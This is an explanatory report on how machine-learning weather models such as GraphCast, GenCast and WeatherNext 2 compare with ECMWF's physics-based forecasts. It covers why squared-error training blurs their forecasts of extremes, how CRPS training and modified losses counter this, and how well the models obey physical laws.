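# How reliable machine-learning weather models are in extreme events

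## What are machine-learning weather models, and where do they beat physics-based forecasts?

A machine-learning weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather data to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. Physics-based models, also called numerical weather prediction models, make the same prediction by solving equations of atmospheric motion and heat. Until a few years ago, they produced all the best global forecasts for the days ahead. The leading producer of physics-based models is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services.

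Since 2022, neural networks have overtaken ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on most measures of average accuracy while using a small fraction of the computing power, and some weather centres already run them operationally. Studies of how well they predict rare and dangerous weather have reached conflicting conclusions, as Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* The average results are much less contested, but the later arguments in this report depend on how researchers obtained them.

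### How a physics-based forecast works

A forecast begins with observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. These cover the globe unevenly, but a computer model needs a value for every variable at every point of a regular grid. Weather centres therefore combine the new observations with their previous forecast, a step called data assimilation. The result is called the analysis, a complete map of the atmosphere at one moment. If the previous forecast gave 18 degrees for some place and a thermometer there shows 20, the analysis will usually fall between the two, closer to whichever source tends to have the smaller error.

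The computer then steps this map forward in time. It divides the atmosphere into grid boxes, calculates how wind, temperature, humidity and pressure in each box will change over a short interval, updates every box, and repeats. The equations cover heat, fluid motion and the conservation of mass (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022, *Pangu-Weather*). Some processes, such as clouds and convection, are too small or too complicated for the grid, so the model uses approximate formulas called parameterizations, which introduce their own errors. Finer grids leave less to approximate but need far more computing. ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, HRES, has a grid spacing of 0.1 degrees, roughly 9 kilometres, and a supercomputer takes around an hour to compute ten days of global weather at that resolution.

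How far ahead a forecast looks is its lead time. A forecast that starts at midnight on Monday and describes noon on Wednesday has a lead time of 60 hours. Errors grow with lead time because the atmosphere is chaotic: small differences in the starting state become large differences later, the "butterfly effect" that Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, give as the reason for forecasting a range of outcomes. To see how hard this limit is, suppose that a starting error of a quarter of a degree doubles every two days. After ten days it has doubled five times and reached 8 degrees. If a better analysis halves the starting error, the forecast reaches the same 8 degrees on day twelve, so a huge improvement in observation has bought two days. (Real errors do not double at a steady rate for ever, but the shape of the problem is the same.)

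A deterministic model gives one value for each place and time, which doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Weather centres therefore also run ensemble models, which give many possible forecasts. ECMWF's IFS ensemble, named after the Integrated Forecasting System that also includes HRES, consists of 50 physics-based forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 15 of the 50 put tomorrow's temperature in a city above 35 degrees, the forecast probability of passing 35 degrees is 30%.

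### How GraphCast and Pangu-Weather work

Both of the models that changed the field learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF built it by running its 2016 forecasting system over the archive of old observations, which produced consistent hourly maps of the whole atmosphere spanning decades. Both models trained on the years 1979 to 2017, which contain 341,880 hourly maps. Each map has 1,038,240 points on a grid of 0.25 degrees, about 28 kilometres at the equator.

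GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the one six hours earlier. For example, it predicts 06:00 from the maps for 18:00 and midnight, then predicts noon from the midnight map and its own 06:00 prediction. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. In each step, the network first transfers the grid values to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe. Neighbouring nodes then exchange information sixteen times along short and long links, and the long links let a signal travel far in few exchanges. A last layer turns the result into a change for every grid point, which the model adds to the latest map.

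Training adjusts the network's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the ERA5 values for the same hour. DeepMind's team began with single six-hour steps and gradually lengthened the sequence to twelve steps, or three days.

Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, takes a single map as input and treats height as a third dimension of the data. Each forecast step carries over the errors of the one before, so its designers tried to keep the number of steps low. They trained four separate networks, which jump ahead by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and the system always uses the longest jump that fits. A 56-hour forecast takes two jumps of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps, where a six-hour network would need 28.

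Neither model contains an equation of motion. Anything they represent about fronts, jet streams or the daily cycle of heating comes from their training examples. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's specialised chips. Pangu-Weather runs in 1.4 seconds on a single graphics processor, which its designers say is more than 10,000 times faster than ECMWF's system.

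Machine-learning weather models still depend on physics-based ones. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were trained on ERA5, which was produced with a physics-based model, and their forecasts start from an analysis that such a model helped to make. Lam and colleagues stress this dependence and present their method as a complement to traditional forecasting. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that most machine-learning models still take their starting state from physics-based assimilation, though the first models that forecast directly from observations are emerging. Google's latest model, *WeatherNext 3* (2026), may be one of these, as the subtitle of its paper mentions raw observations.

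### How researchers measure average accuracy

The usual measure for single-valued forecasts is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. If a forecast is wrong by 1, 1 and 4 degrees at three places, the squared errors average 6 and the RMSE is about 2.4 degrees. This is higher than the plain average error of 2 degrees because squaring gives the large miss more weight. Since grid boxes shrink towards the poles, researchers also weight each box by the cosine of its latitude, so a box at 60 degrees north counts half as much as one on the equator.

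Ensembles need a measure that judges the whole range of forecasts. The standard one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, and lower is better. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be no higher than z, and let y be the temperature that occurs. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where the term in square brackets is 0 below the observed temperature and 1 from there on. The score adds up, over all temperatures, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the answer that perfect foresight would have given. For an ensemble there is an easier route to the same number: take the average distance between the members and the outcome, and subtract half the average distance between the members themselves.

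Suppose four members forecast 28, 30, 31 and 35 degrees, and the actual temperature is 34. The members miss by 6, 4, 3 and 1 degrees, an average of 3.5. Subtracting half the average distance between members, which is 1.375 (counting all sixteen pairings, including each member with itself), gives a CRPS of about 2.1. A narrower ensemble of 30, 31, 31 and 32 has the same mean, 31, but scores worse, about 2.6, because none of its members reached 34. If the temperature had been 31, the narrow ensemble would have scored better, about 0.1 against 0.6. Over many days, the ensemble whose spread matches the real uncertainty gets the best average score. A single-valued forecast has no spread to subtract, so its CRPS is the size of its error.

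Both measures need a reference to count as the truth, either ERA5 or the HRES analysis. The HRES analysis, which papers call HRES-fc0, is ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast. The two references do not match exactly. If ERA5 has 30.0 degrees for one place and hour and the HRES analysis has 30.8, a forecast of 30.5 is 0.5 degrees too warm against ERA5 and 0.3 degrees too cold against the HRES analysis. An HRES forecast at lead time zero would have no error against its own analysis but an error of 0.8 degrees against ERA5.

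Lam and colleagues dealt with this by scoring GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against the HRES analysis. They also noticed that starting from ERA5 could give GraphCast an advantage. The ERA5 map for midnight uses observations made up to nine hours after midnight, whereas HRES uses only those made up to three hours after. The ERA5 maps for 06:00 and 18:00 have the same three-hour limit as HRES, so the team started GraphCast's test forecasts only from those.

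WeatherBench is an open benchmark that sets shared rules for evaluating weather forecasts. *WeatherBench 2* updated it, and *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) reports that the latest version is WeatherBench-X. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* uses the WeatherBench 2 protocol to test NeuralGCM, a hybrid that joins a physics-based core to learned components. The paper averages results over all 732 forecasts that start at noon or midnight in 2020, a year outside the training data. The protocol averages every forecast onto a coarse 1.5-degree grid, then scores the machine-learning models against ERA5 and ECMWF's forecasts against the HRES analysis.

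That last step makes comparison between models of different resolution fair, but it smooths out local extremes. One coarse box covers 36 boxes of a quarter-degree grid. If one of those is at 42 degrees and the other 35 are at 36 degrees, the coarse value is just under 36.2 degrees, so a local peak six degrees above its surroundings almost disappears.

### The results against ECMWF

Pangu-Weather's result came first. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, tested the model on 2018, using ERA5 as the truth. They reported a lower root-mean-square error (RMSE) than ECMWF's operational forecast for every variable tested, at every lead time from one hour to seven days, typically by about 10%. Their main example is the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, which governs the movement of weather systems.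 Pangu-Weather's five-day RMSE there was 296.7 m²/s² of geopotential, against 333.7 for ECMWF's forecast, or roughly 30 metres of height against 34.

The test design somewhat favoured Pangu-Weather, because the model was trained on, started from and evaluated against ERA5. No weather service has ERA5 data for the current day when it must issue a forecast. Bi and colleagues say that performance on real-world data needs further investigation. They also list the model's smooth forecasts as a limitation, because smoothing can lead it to underestimate extremes.

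GraphCast was tested more carefully, on 1,380 targets: 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times, every twelve hours out to ten days. On the weather of 2018, it had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of the targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, at levels that GraphCast's training had weighted lightly. Without the two highest levels, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. Blurring a forecast can lower its RMSE, so Lam and colleagues also blurred each system's forecasts by the amount that suited it best, and GraphCast still led on 88.0% of the targets.

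Both of these models are deterministic, so there was no fair machine-learning comparison for the IFS ensemble until GenCast, also from Google DeepMind. GenCast starts each step from random noise and refines it into a plausible weather map for twelve hours later. Different noise gives a different map, so the model can produce as many forecasts as its users want. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) compared 50 GenCast members with the 50 members of the IFS ensemble for 2019, scoring each ensemble against its own analysis. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. They caution that the targets, as in every scorecard of this kind, are not independent, since temperature at one height is closely related to temperature at the next. The 97.2% therefore describes how widely GenCast leads and should not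 be read as more than a thousand separate wins.

WeatherNext 2 has since outperformed GenCast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the model under the name FGN. It consists of four separately trained networks that contribute 14 ensemble members each. At every step, 32 random numbers perturb the network, which produces the differences between members. Each step takes a single pass through the network, so a 15-day forecast takes less than a minute, about eight times faster than with GenCast. In a test on 2023, both models started from the HRES analysis and were scored against it. WeatherNext 2 had a better CRPS on 99.9% of targets, with an average improvement of 6.5%. This test is closer to daily practice than the earlier ones because the HRES analysis is available in real time.

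Wessel and colleagues compared the models directly with ECMWF's IFS ensemble on temperature two metres above land throughout 2022. At a lead time of 72 hours, WeatherNext 2 improved on the ensemble's CRPS by 25% and GenCast by 17%, very large margins in a field where a few per cent is notable. Part of the gap comes from a known weakness of the raw IFS ensemble, whose members are too close together near the ground. Weather services usually correct such faults statistically before publishing, so few people receive the raw forecast. A standard correction improved the IFS ensemble by 14%. Compared with the corrected forecast, WeatherNext 2's error is about 13% smaller (0.75 divided by 0.86) and GenCast's only 3 or 4%, so much of GenCast's advantage in this variable is over the uncorrected forecast.

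| Model | Test year | Opponent | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 2018 | ECMWF operational forecast | RMSE | Better on every tested variable, typically by 10% | Bi and colleagues |
| GraphCast | 2018 | HRES | RMSE | Better on 90.3% of 1,380 targets | Lam and colleagues |
| GenCast | 2019 | IFS ensemble | CRPS | Significantly better on 97.2% of 1,320 targets | Price and colleagues |
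| WeatherNext 2 | 2023 | GenCast | CRPS | Better on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average | Alet and colleagues |
| WeatherNext 2 | 2022 | IFS ensemble | CRPS, temperature over land at 72 hours | 25% better | Wessel and colleagues |
| GenCast | 2022 | IFS ensemble | CRPS, temperature over land at 72 hours | 17% better | Wessel and colleagues |

Other groups have reached a similar level. ECMWF now has a machine-learning model, the AIFS, with an ensemble version that is trained on the CRPS, as WeatherNext 2 is. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, count that version and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 among the systems that rival or outperform the IFS ensemble on standard benchmarks. Microsoft's Aurora is deterministic, and Biegert and colleagues place it with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather among the models that compete with physics-based forecasts. The percentages in different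 papers come from different years, grids, comparison models and reference data, so a ranking across papers would mostly reflect those choices.

### Why a global average reveals little about rare events

The score for each of GraphCast's 1,380 targets combines about 750 million errors, from about a million grid points in each of some 730 forecasts. If one case in a thousand is extreme, the score includes 750,000 extreme cases, but they make up only 0.1% of the total and may have little effect on the result.

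Suppose a physics-based model has a typical error of 1 degree on ordinary cases and 3 degrees on the extreme 0.1%. Its mean square error is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 9 = 1.008, and its RMSE is 1.004 degrees. If its error on the extremes doubles to 6 degrees, the RMSE rises by 1.3%, to 1.017 degrees. A score that does not square the errors, such as the CRPS, rises by 0.3%.

A machine-learning model that is slightly more accurate than a physics-based model on ordinary days can have a better average score even if it is much worse in extremes. For example, if about one case in 1,000 is extreme, the physics-based model might have an error of 1 degree in ordinary cases and 3 degrees in extremes, while the machine-learning model has errors of 0.9 and 6 degrees. The machine-learning model's RMSE is still more than 8% lower, at 0.919 degrees against 1.004. Its error in extremes would have to exceed 14 degrees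 for the two models to have the same RMSE. Checking many targets doesn't solve this problem, because all 1,380 on the scorecard are averages of this kind and each could hide the same failure.

This doesn't show that the models fail on extremes, since the same arithmetic would hide a large improvement just as well. To find out, researchers have to score extreme cases separately, and the developers did some of this from the start. Lam and colleagues compared how well GraphCast and HRES identified summer temperatures in the hottest 2% for their place, month and hour. GraphCast did better five and ten days ahead, and HRES did better twelve hours ahead. At that threshold, though, an "extreme" occurs about one day in fifty, so a single summer probably includes one. Price and colleagues tested much rarer temperatures and winds, beyond the 99.99th percentile, and found that GenCast beat the IFS ensemble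 there too.

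## Why do some of these models produce forecasts that are too smooth?

GraphCast's forecasts lose detail at longer lead times. Fronts widen, storms weaken, and after several days the forecast map is smoother than real weather maps. This is mostly because GraphCast's developers trained it to minimize squared error. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the outcomes still possible given the present conditions, which statisticians call the conditional mean.

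### Why squared error rewards the average

Suppose that, given today's conditions, there is a 70% chance that a cold front reaches a city on time and the temperature on Friday afternoon reaches 36 degrees, and a 30% chance that the front is late and the temperature reaches 42. The record for the month is 40. A deterministic model has to forecast one temperature, and the table shows the expected error of four ways to choose it.

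| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 36 degrees | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| 37.8 degrees (the mean) | 7.56 | 2.52 |
| 42 degrees | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 36 or 42, drawn at random with the true probabilities | 15.12 | 2.52 |

The mean has the lowest expected squared error for any set of outcomes, including this one. The expected squared error of a forecast f is the variance of the outcomes plus (f − mean)². The variance, 7.56 in this case, does not depend on the forecast, and the second term is zero only when f is the mean.

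In this example, the temperature on Friday cannot be 37.8 degrees. That forecast is also 2.2 degrees below the record, so readers don't learn that there is a 30% chance of breaking it. More data or a larger network would not help, since a perfect model trained this way would still forecast 37.8. Wessel and colleagues therefore attribute muted extremes to the training target rather than to a deficiency of the model. Their explanation is statistically correct, but the forecast still fails to warn people about the possible record.

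HRES behaves more like the last row of the table, because it follows a single physically possible course of the weather. A random draw from the true distribution always has twice the expected squared error of the distribution's mean, so its RMSE is 41% higher even though nothing is wrong with it. HRES starts from the best available analysis and should do somewhat better than a random draw, but RMSE still puts it at a similar disadvantage. This is why Lam and colleagues repeated their comparison with both systems optimally blurred.

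Training on absolute error, as Huawei did with Pangu-Weather, doesn't solve the problem. The expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which in this example is 36 degrees, even further from the record.

Averaging also causes errors in wind speed. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 20 metres per second from the west or from the east, the average of the two is no wind. Price and colleagues found a large negative bias in wind speeds computed from GraphCast's forecasts, and almost none in those computed from GenCast's.

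### The double penalty

In the 1990s, meteorologists described the same effect as a problem in scoring physics-based models. They called it the double penalty, because a sharp storm in the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the model forecast it and one where it occurred.

Suppose a storm with winds of 30 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two neighbouring areas, and the area it misses will have winds of 5. A forecast that puts the storm in the first area is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 25 in both areas, so its squared errors add up to 1,250, and the average over the two outcomes is 625. A forecast of 5 in both areas is always wrong by 25 in one of them, which also gives 625. A forecast of 17.5 in both areas is always wrong by 12.5 in each, which gives 312.5. This smoothed forecast has half the average squared error of the other two,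 although neither area will have winds of 17.5 and the forecast would never reach a warning threshold of 25.

Small features suffer most. For a wave-like feature, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the mean squared error as A²[1 − cos(ℓΔθ)], where A is the height of the wave, ℓ is the number of waves that fit around the globe and Δθ is the displacement as an angle. Leaving the feature out altogether costs A²/2. A sharp forecast is therefore worth making only if the displacement is less than a sixth of a wavelength. A cluster of thunderstorms with a wavelength of 200 kilometres, forecast 50 kilometres from its true position, costs twice as much as no thunderstorms at all. For a planetary wave 8,000 kilometres long, the same displacement hardly matters. (The paper puts the ratio between these two penalties at 1,600, using an approximation for small angles. The full formula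 gives about 1,300.)

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how much a model should blur. Let the true weather at some scale have a standard deviation of 1, let the forecast have a standard deviation of s, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The expected squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sρ,

which is lowest when s = ρ. If a model can predict features of some size only to a correlation of 0.5, it scores best by showing them at half their real strength. Its squared error is then 0.75, against 1.0 at full strength. When the correlation is 0.9 the two errors are 0.19 and 0.20, so a sharp forecast costs almost nothing while the weather is still predictable.

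The team at Canada's national weather service also saw this happen during training, when they tracked temperature features about 400 kilometres across in a coarse version of GraphCast. The strength of these features in the forecasts closely matched their agreement with the real ones throughout. The network first smoothed the features away, then gradually restored them as it learned to predict them.

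### How power spectra reveal the blur

A power spectrum splits a weather map into waves of different lengths and gives the strength of each. Researchers compare the forecast's spectrum with that of the analysis for the same hour. If the forecast has much less power at short wavelengths, it is too smooth.

Subich and colleagues define a model's effective resolution as the wavelength at which it has lost a quarter of the real power. In five-day forecasts, GraphCast reaches that point at about 1,250 kilometres, although its grid spacing is about 28 kilometres. They admit that the one-quarter cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and a different one would change the figure. Lam and colleagues had already seen the loss in their own spectra, where it grew with lead time, and attributed it to training on squared error. They also point out that short wavelengths contribute little to the total power, which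 helps explain how a model can lose power at those wavelengths and still have the lowest RMSE.

Training on forecasts several days long adds to the blur. Most features are still predictable six hours ahead, so the conditional mean is fairly sharp, but many are not predictable three days ahead. When developers train a network on a chain of twelve six-hour steps, they train it to keep squared error low at the end of the chain as well as the beginning, and it can do this only by smoothing along the way. Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts at longer lead times became smoother as its training was extended to 72-hour forecasts. Developers accept this because training on longer forecasts improves average scores at longer lead times.

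*GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) describes a satellite-based model that predicts clouds a few hours ahead. Its developers made the opposite choice and avoided multi-step training, because it would have blurred fast-changing clouds, and they accepted some extra noise. The forecasts still became smoother from the first hour to the third, since each step starts from the slightly smoothed output of the one before. The physics-based model in the same test kept its detail.

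These models' forecasts approximate the conditional mean well but not exactly, because feeding an average map into the next step does not produce the average of all the maps that could have followed. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) cites a test in which the spectrum of Pangu-Weather's blurred forecasts did not match that of the IFS ensemble's mean. The training target also doesn't explain every fault. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the models' lack of a butterfly effect mainly to coarse training data.

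Blur also affects some variables more than others. Temperature two metres above the ground shows little smoothing in GraphCast's spectra, probably because it depends strongly on elevation, which the model always receives as an input. In a comparison with North American weather stations, Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast's five-day forecasts had a realistic range of temperatures but winds that were too weak at every percentile. That comparison pools all stations, so much of the temperature range comes from differences between hot and cold places. The model could still pull each place towards its own normal temperature without this showing in the pooled results.

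### Changing the loss function

One remedy keeps the deterministic model and changes what its training rewards. Subich and colleagues first rewrite the squared error for each wavelength as the sum of two parts:

(√Pf − √Pa)² + 2√(Pf·Pa)·(1 − C).

Pf and Pa are the power of the forecast and of the analysis at that wavelength, and C is their coherence, a correlation that measures whether the waves are in the right places. The first part penalizes waves that are too strong or too weak. The second penalizes misplaced waves, but it also shrinks when the forecast gets weaker, which rewards blurring. Replacing √(Pf·Pa) with the larger of Pf and Pa removes this reward.

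At a wavelength where the real power is 1 and the coherence is 0.5, ordinary squared error is 1.0 for a forecast with the real amplitude and 0.75 for one with half that amplitude, so the network learns to blur. Under the modified loss, the full-amplitude forecast still scores 1.0, but the half-amplitude one scores 1.25.

Subich and colleagues trained the published GraphCast model further with this loss. This took about 26 days on a single graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train such a model from scratch. In tests on 2022, the effective resolution improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres, and surface winds became stronger and more realistic. The two figures reflect opposite errors, because the original model has too little detail at scales finer than its effective resolution, whereas in long forecasts the new one has slightly too much. Rain forecasts became worse at short lead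 times, probably because rain is patchy and never negative, which makes it hard to represent as a combination of waves.

How much sharpening raises the RMSE depends on how the forecast is used. By the formula above, a single sharp forecast must have a higher RMSE than a blurred one with the same correlation. But when the team averaged nine forecasts started at 12-hour intervals, the RMSE of the average changed little. The CRPS improved for most variables, though some of the gain came from extra training rather than the new loss. For temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, five days ahead, the CRPS fell from 0.691 to 0.653. Training the same model for equally long on plain absolute error brought it to 0.654, and that model was still blurry, so a better CRPS doesn't prove that a forecast is sharp.

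### Sampling whole weather maps

GenCast avoids averaging possible outcomes by producing one at a time. It is a diffusion model, a type of network also used to generate images. In training, its developers take a real weather map, add random noise to it, and adjust the network to recover the clean map from the noisy one and the two preceding maps. To make a forecast, they start from random noise and apply the network repeatedly, removing a little of the noise each time.

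This training also uses squared error. In the temperature example, the network's first guess from pure noise would be about 37.8 degrees, the mean. But the sampler moves only part of the way towards that guess, so some of the random starting noise remains. In a run where the value drifts towards 42, the remaining noise becomes small enough for the network to detect a late front, and its next guesses move to 42. Over many runs, about 70% end near 36 and 30% near 42, so a user can estimate the chance of a record from the share of runs above 40.

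GenCast does this for the whole globe at once, so a sample in which a front reaches one city late should also have it reach the next city late. Its developers trained it only on single 12-hour steps, which removes the second source of blur.

Price and colleagues illustrate this with Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. Individual GenCast forecasts of humidity were sharp both one day and fifteen days ahead, with spectra close to ERA5's. The average of 50 of these forecasts was blurry, and so was GraphCast's single forecast. This matches the theory, but the example covers only one storm and comes from GenCast's developers.

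A single GenCast sample is sharp, but even if the samples were perfect, its RMSE would be about 41% higher than that of the true mean. Averaging 50 perfect samples would remove nearly all of this extra error, leaving an RMSE only 1% higher than the true mean's. GenCast's average had an RMSE at least as good as the IFS ensemble's on 96% of targets. The remaining drawback is computing time, because every step takes several passes through the network.

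### Injecting noise and training on the CRPS

WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS produce a range of forecasts by feeding random numbers into the network, and need only one pass through it per forecast step. During training, the developers run a small group of forecasts from the same state (two, for WeatherNext 2) and score them together, using a version of the CRPS that corrects for the small number of forecasts. With two forecasts, the score is the average of their absolute errors minus half the distance between them.

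In the temperature example, two members that both forecast 36 degrees score 1.8 on average, and two that both forecast the mean score 2.52. If each member is an independent draw from the true distribution, the average miss is also 2.52, but the members are on average 2.52 degrees apart. The score subtracts half of that distance, which brings it down to 1.26. The network gets its lowest average score when its random numbers reproduce the true distribution of outcomes. The same holds over several forecast steps, so multi-day training no longer favors smooth forecasts.

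With two ensemble members, the corrected score is zero whenever one matches the outcome exactly, however far off the other is. To avoid this, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, mix 95% of this score with 5% of the ordinary CRPS.

The CRPS scores each place separately, so a network could get every city's probabilities right and still produce maps in which neighbouring cities have unrelated weather. WeatherNext 2 discourages this by using the same 32 random numbers for the entire globe at each step, so its 87 million output values can vary in only 32 independent ways. Alet and colleagues speculate that the easiest way for the network to get all the places right under this limit is to learn how they depend on each other. Their tests support this, with WeatherNext 2 beating GenCast by 8.7% on regional averages and 7.5% on regional maxima.

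Judged by their spectra, WeatherNext 2's forecasts are generally as sharp as the HRES analysis out to 15 days. Smooth variables such as the height of pressure surfaces have some extra power at wavelengths around 100 kilometres, and maps of high-altitude humidity sometimes show faint honeycomb patterns from the network's internal mesh. One of the trained networks produced unstable forecasts, and the developers replaced it after noticing its odd spectra.

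AIFS-CRPS also keeps its detail over ten days, while the version of AIFS that ECMWF trained on squared error loses it steadily. At first the CRPS version had the opposite problem, with small ripples that grew with lead time until the pressure contours looked wiggly. The ripples grew because the network added its forecast change to the previous map, and any error in removing an old feature stayed in the forecast. ECMWF solved this by coarsening the previous map before adding the change, so the network has to create the fine detail afresh at every step.

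WeatherNext 2 and AIFS-CRPS did this without losing accuracy. WeatherNext 2's ensemble mean had a lower RMSE than GenCast's on every target, by 5.8% on average, and AIFS-CRPS improved on the IFS ensemble by 5 to 20% for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere. Wessel and colleagues find that WeatherNext 2 and GenCast also forecast record heat better than the IFS ensemble.

### What a realistic spectrum leaves open

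A spectrum measures how much fine detail a map has, but not where that detail is. *HealDA* (2026) describes forecasts that Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 made from starting maps that were too smooth. As the forecasts progressed, the network filled in the missing detail, and the forecasts' spectra became almost identical to ERA5's. They were still less accurate than forecasts started from ERA5, mainly because of large-scale errors in the starting maps. A realistic spectrum also doesn't show that wind and pressure are in physical balance.

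A model can also produce as much detail as its grid allows and still miss local peaks. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) compared single members of several ensembles with measurements at weather stations. AIFS-CRPS underestimated rainfall because of its coarse grid. Every model, including the physics-based one, underestimated wind speed, partly because a grid value represents an area while a station measures a point.

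## Do the forecasts obey the laws of physics?

Machine-learning weather models break some physical laws, mostly by small amounts. Models such as GraphCast contain no equation of motion, so nothing forces their winds, pressures and temperatures to stay consistent with one another. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, conclude from such violations that future models need better physical constraints to predict extreme events reliably. They may be right, but they measured the violations, not how well the models forecast extremes, and the two are less closely linked than they seem.

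### What physical consistency means

Air accelerates from high pressure towards low, and the Earth's rotation turns it to the right in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern. Away from the equator and the ground, large-scale winds therefore settle into geostrophic balance, blowing along the lines of equal pressure and faster where the lines are closer together. At 45 degrees north, if the height of a pressure surface falls by 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres, the balanced wind is about 9.5 metres per second. A forecast with that slope and a wind of 3 metres per second would be inconsistent. Real winds depart somewhat from balance, and air converges, rises and produces rain where they do, so a realistic forecast needs the right amount of imbalance. Hydrostatic balance similarly links temperature to height. Warm air takes up more room, so a warmer layer between two pressure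 surfaces must be thicker.

Conservation laws are simpler. The mass of dry air in the atmosphere stays the same over a ten-day forecast, while total water and energy change only through flows such as evaporation, rain and radiation.

The last test concerns the butterfly effect in a narrower sense than sensitivity to the starting state, namely that useful forecasts can extend only so far ahead, however small the starting error. If errors always doubled every two days, as in the earlier example, each halving of the starting error would add two days of useful forecast, without limit. In physics-based simulations, however, tiny errors grow much faster than large ones, first in thunderstorms and then at larger and larger scales. Successive halvings might then add two days, one day, half a day and so on, so better observations could never add more than four days in total. Estimates from such simulations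 put the limit for the whole atmosphere at about two weeks.

### The first tests, on Pangu-Weather

The early tests all used Pangu-Weather, because Huawei had published the trained networks. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) compared it with ERA5 and with physics-based forecasts from ECMWF, where Bonavita works. The unbalanced part of Pangu-Weather's wind was too weak and weakened further as the forecast went on. Rising and sinking motion, which he calculated from the horizontal winds over the oceans, was about 40% weaker than in forecasts by the physics-based model behind ERA5. He averaged these figures over only a few days in September 2023, but the deficit is large and consistent with the smoothing that the model's training produces.

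In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether the network had learned any dynamics. They started it from an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any map in its training data, and added one local disturbance. The disturbances spread at plausible speeds, though they had expected the effects to appear all over the globe at once because nothing in the training prevents this.

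In their hardest test of Pangu-Weather, Hakim and Masanam put a 100-metre dip in a pressure surface without the matching wind, a state that hardly occurs in nature. After one hour, air in the forecast was flowing into the dip at about 5 metres per second. After three hours the wind had doubled and was turning to the right, and after six it blew almost along the height contours, as theory predicts. In another test, weak tropical lows grew into hurricanes only if they began more than about 5 hectopascals deep, and a low in completely dry air decayed. Hakim and Masanam judged the results by their general agreement with theory and earlier studies and did not run a physics-based model for comparison, so they cannot say how large the remaining errors are.

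*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a German physics-based model, by starting both from sets of slightly different weather maps for 26 June 2021. When the initial differences were a thousandth of today's real uncertainty about the starting conditions, ICON's differences grew explosively within hours. In Pangu-Weather, the variance of the winds across the set only tripled in three days and ended about 100,000 times lower than ICON's. With differences of realistic size, the two models mostly agreed, although Pangu-Weather's variance was still too low by a factor of 1.9 after three days.

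### What tests of newer models found

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) repeated the experiment with six machine-learning models, including GraphCast, Aurora and GenCast. Some showed no fast error growth. In the others, it came from numerical noise, and for some models it depended on the type of processor they ran on. Since architecture and size made little difference, Selz and Craig suspect that the training data is the cause.

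Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested that suspicion by running each of Pangu-Weather's four networks on its own. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed useful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. Errors in the 1-hour network's forecasts grew at close to ICON's fast rate, but those forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse steps learns the average effect of storms on large-scale weather, without the rapid error growth that comes with simulating the storms. Shorter steps also mean more steps, and errors carry over from each step to the next, which may account for part of the loss. They found the same trade-off in a simple mathematical system of slow and fast variables. The networks with the most complete training data behaved most like the real system but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse.

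They also trained networks to run the weather backward. Friction and mixing should make this practically impossible, yet a network trained on ERA5 made useful backward forecasts out to 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forward forecasts.

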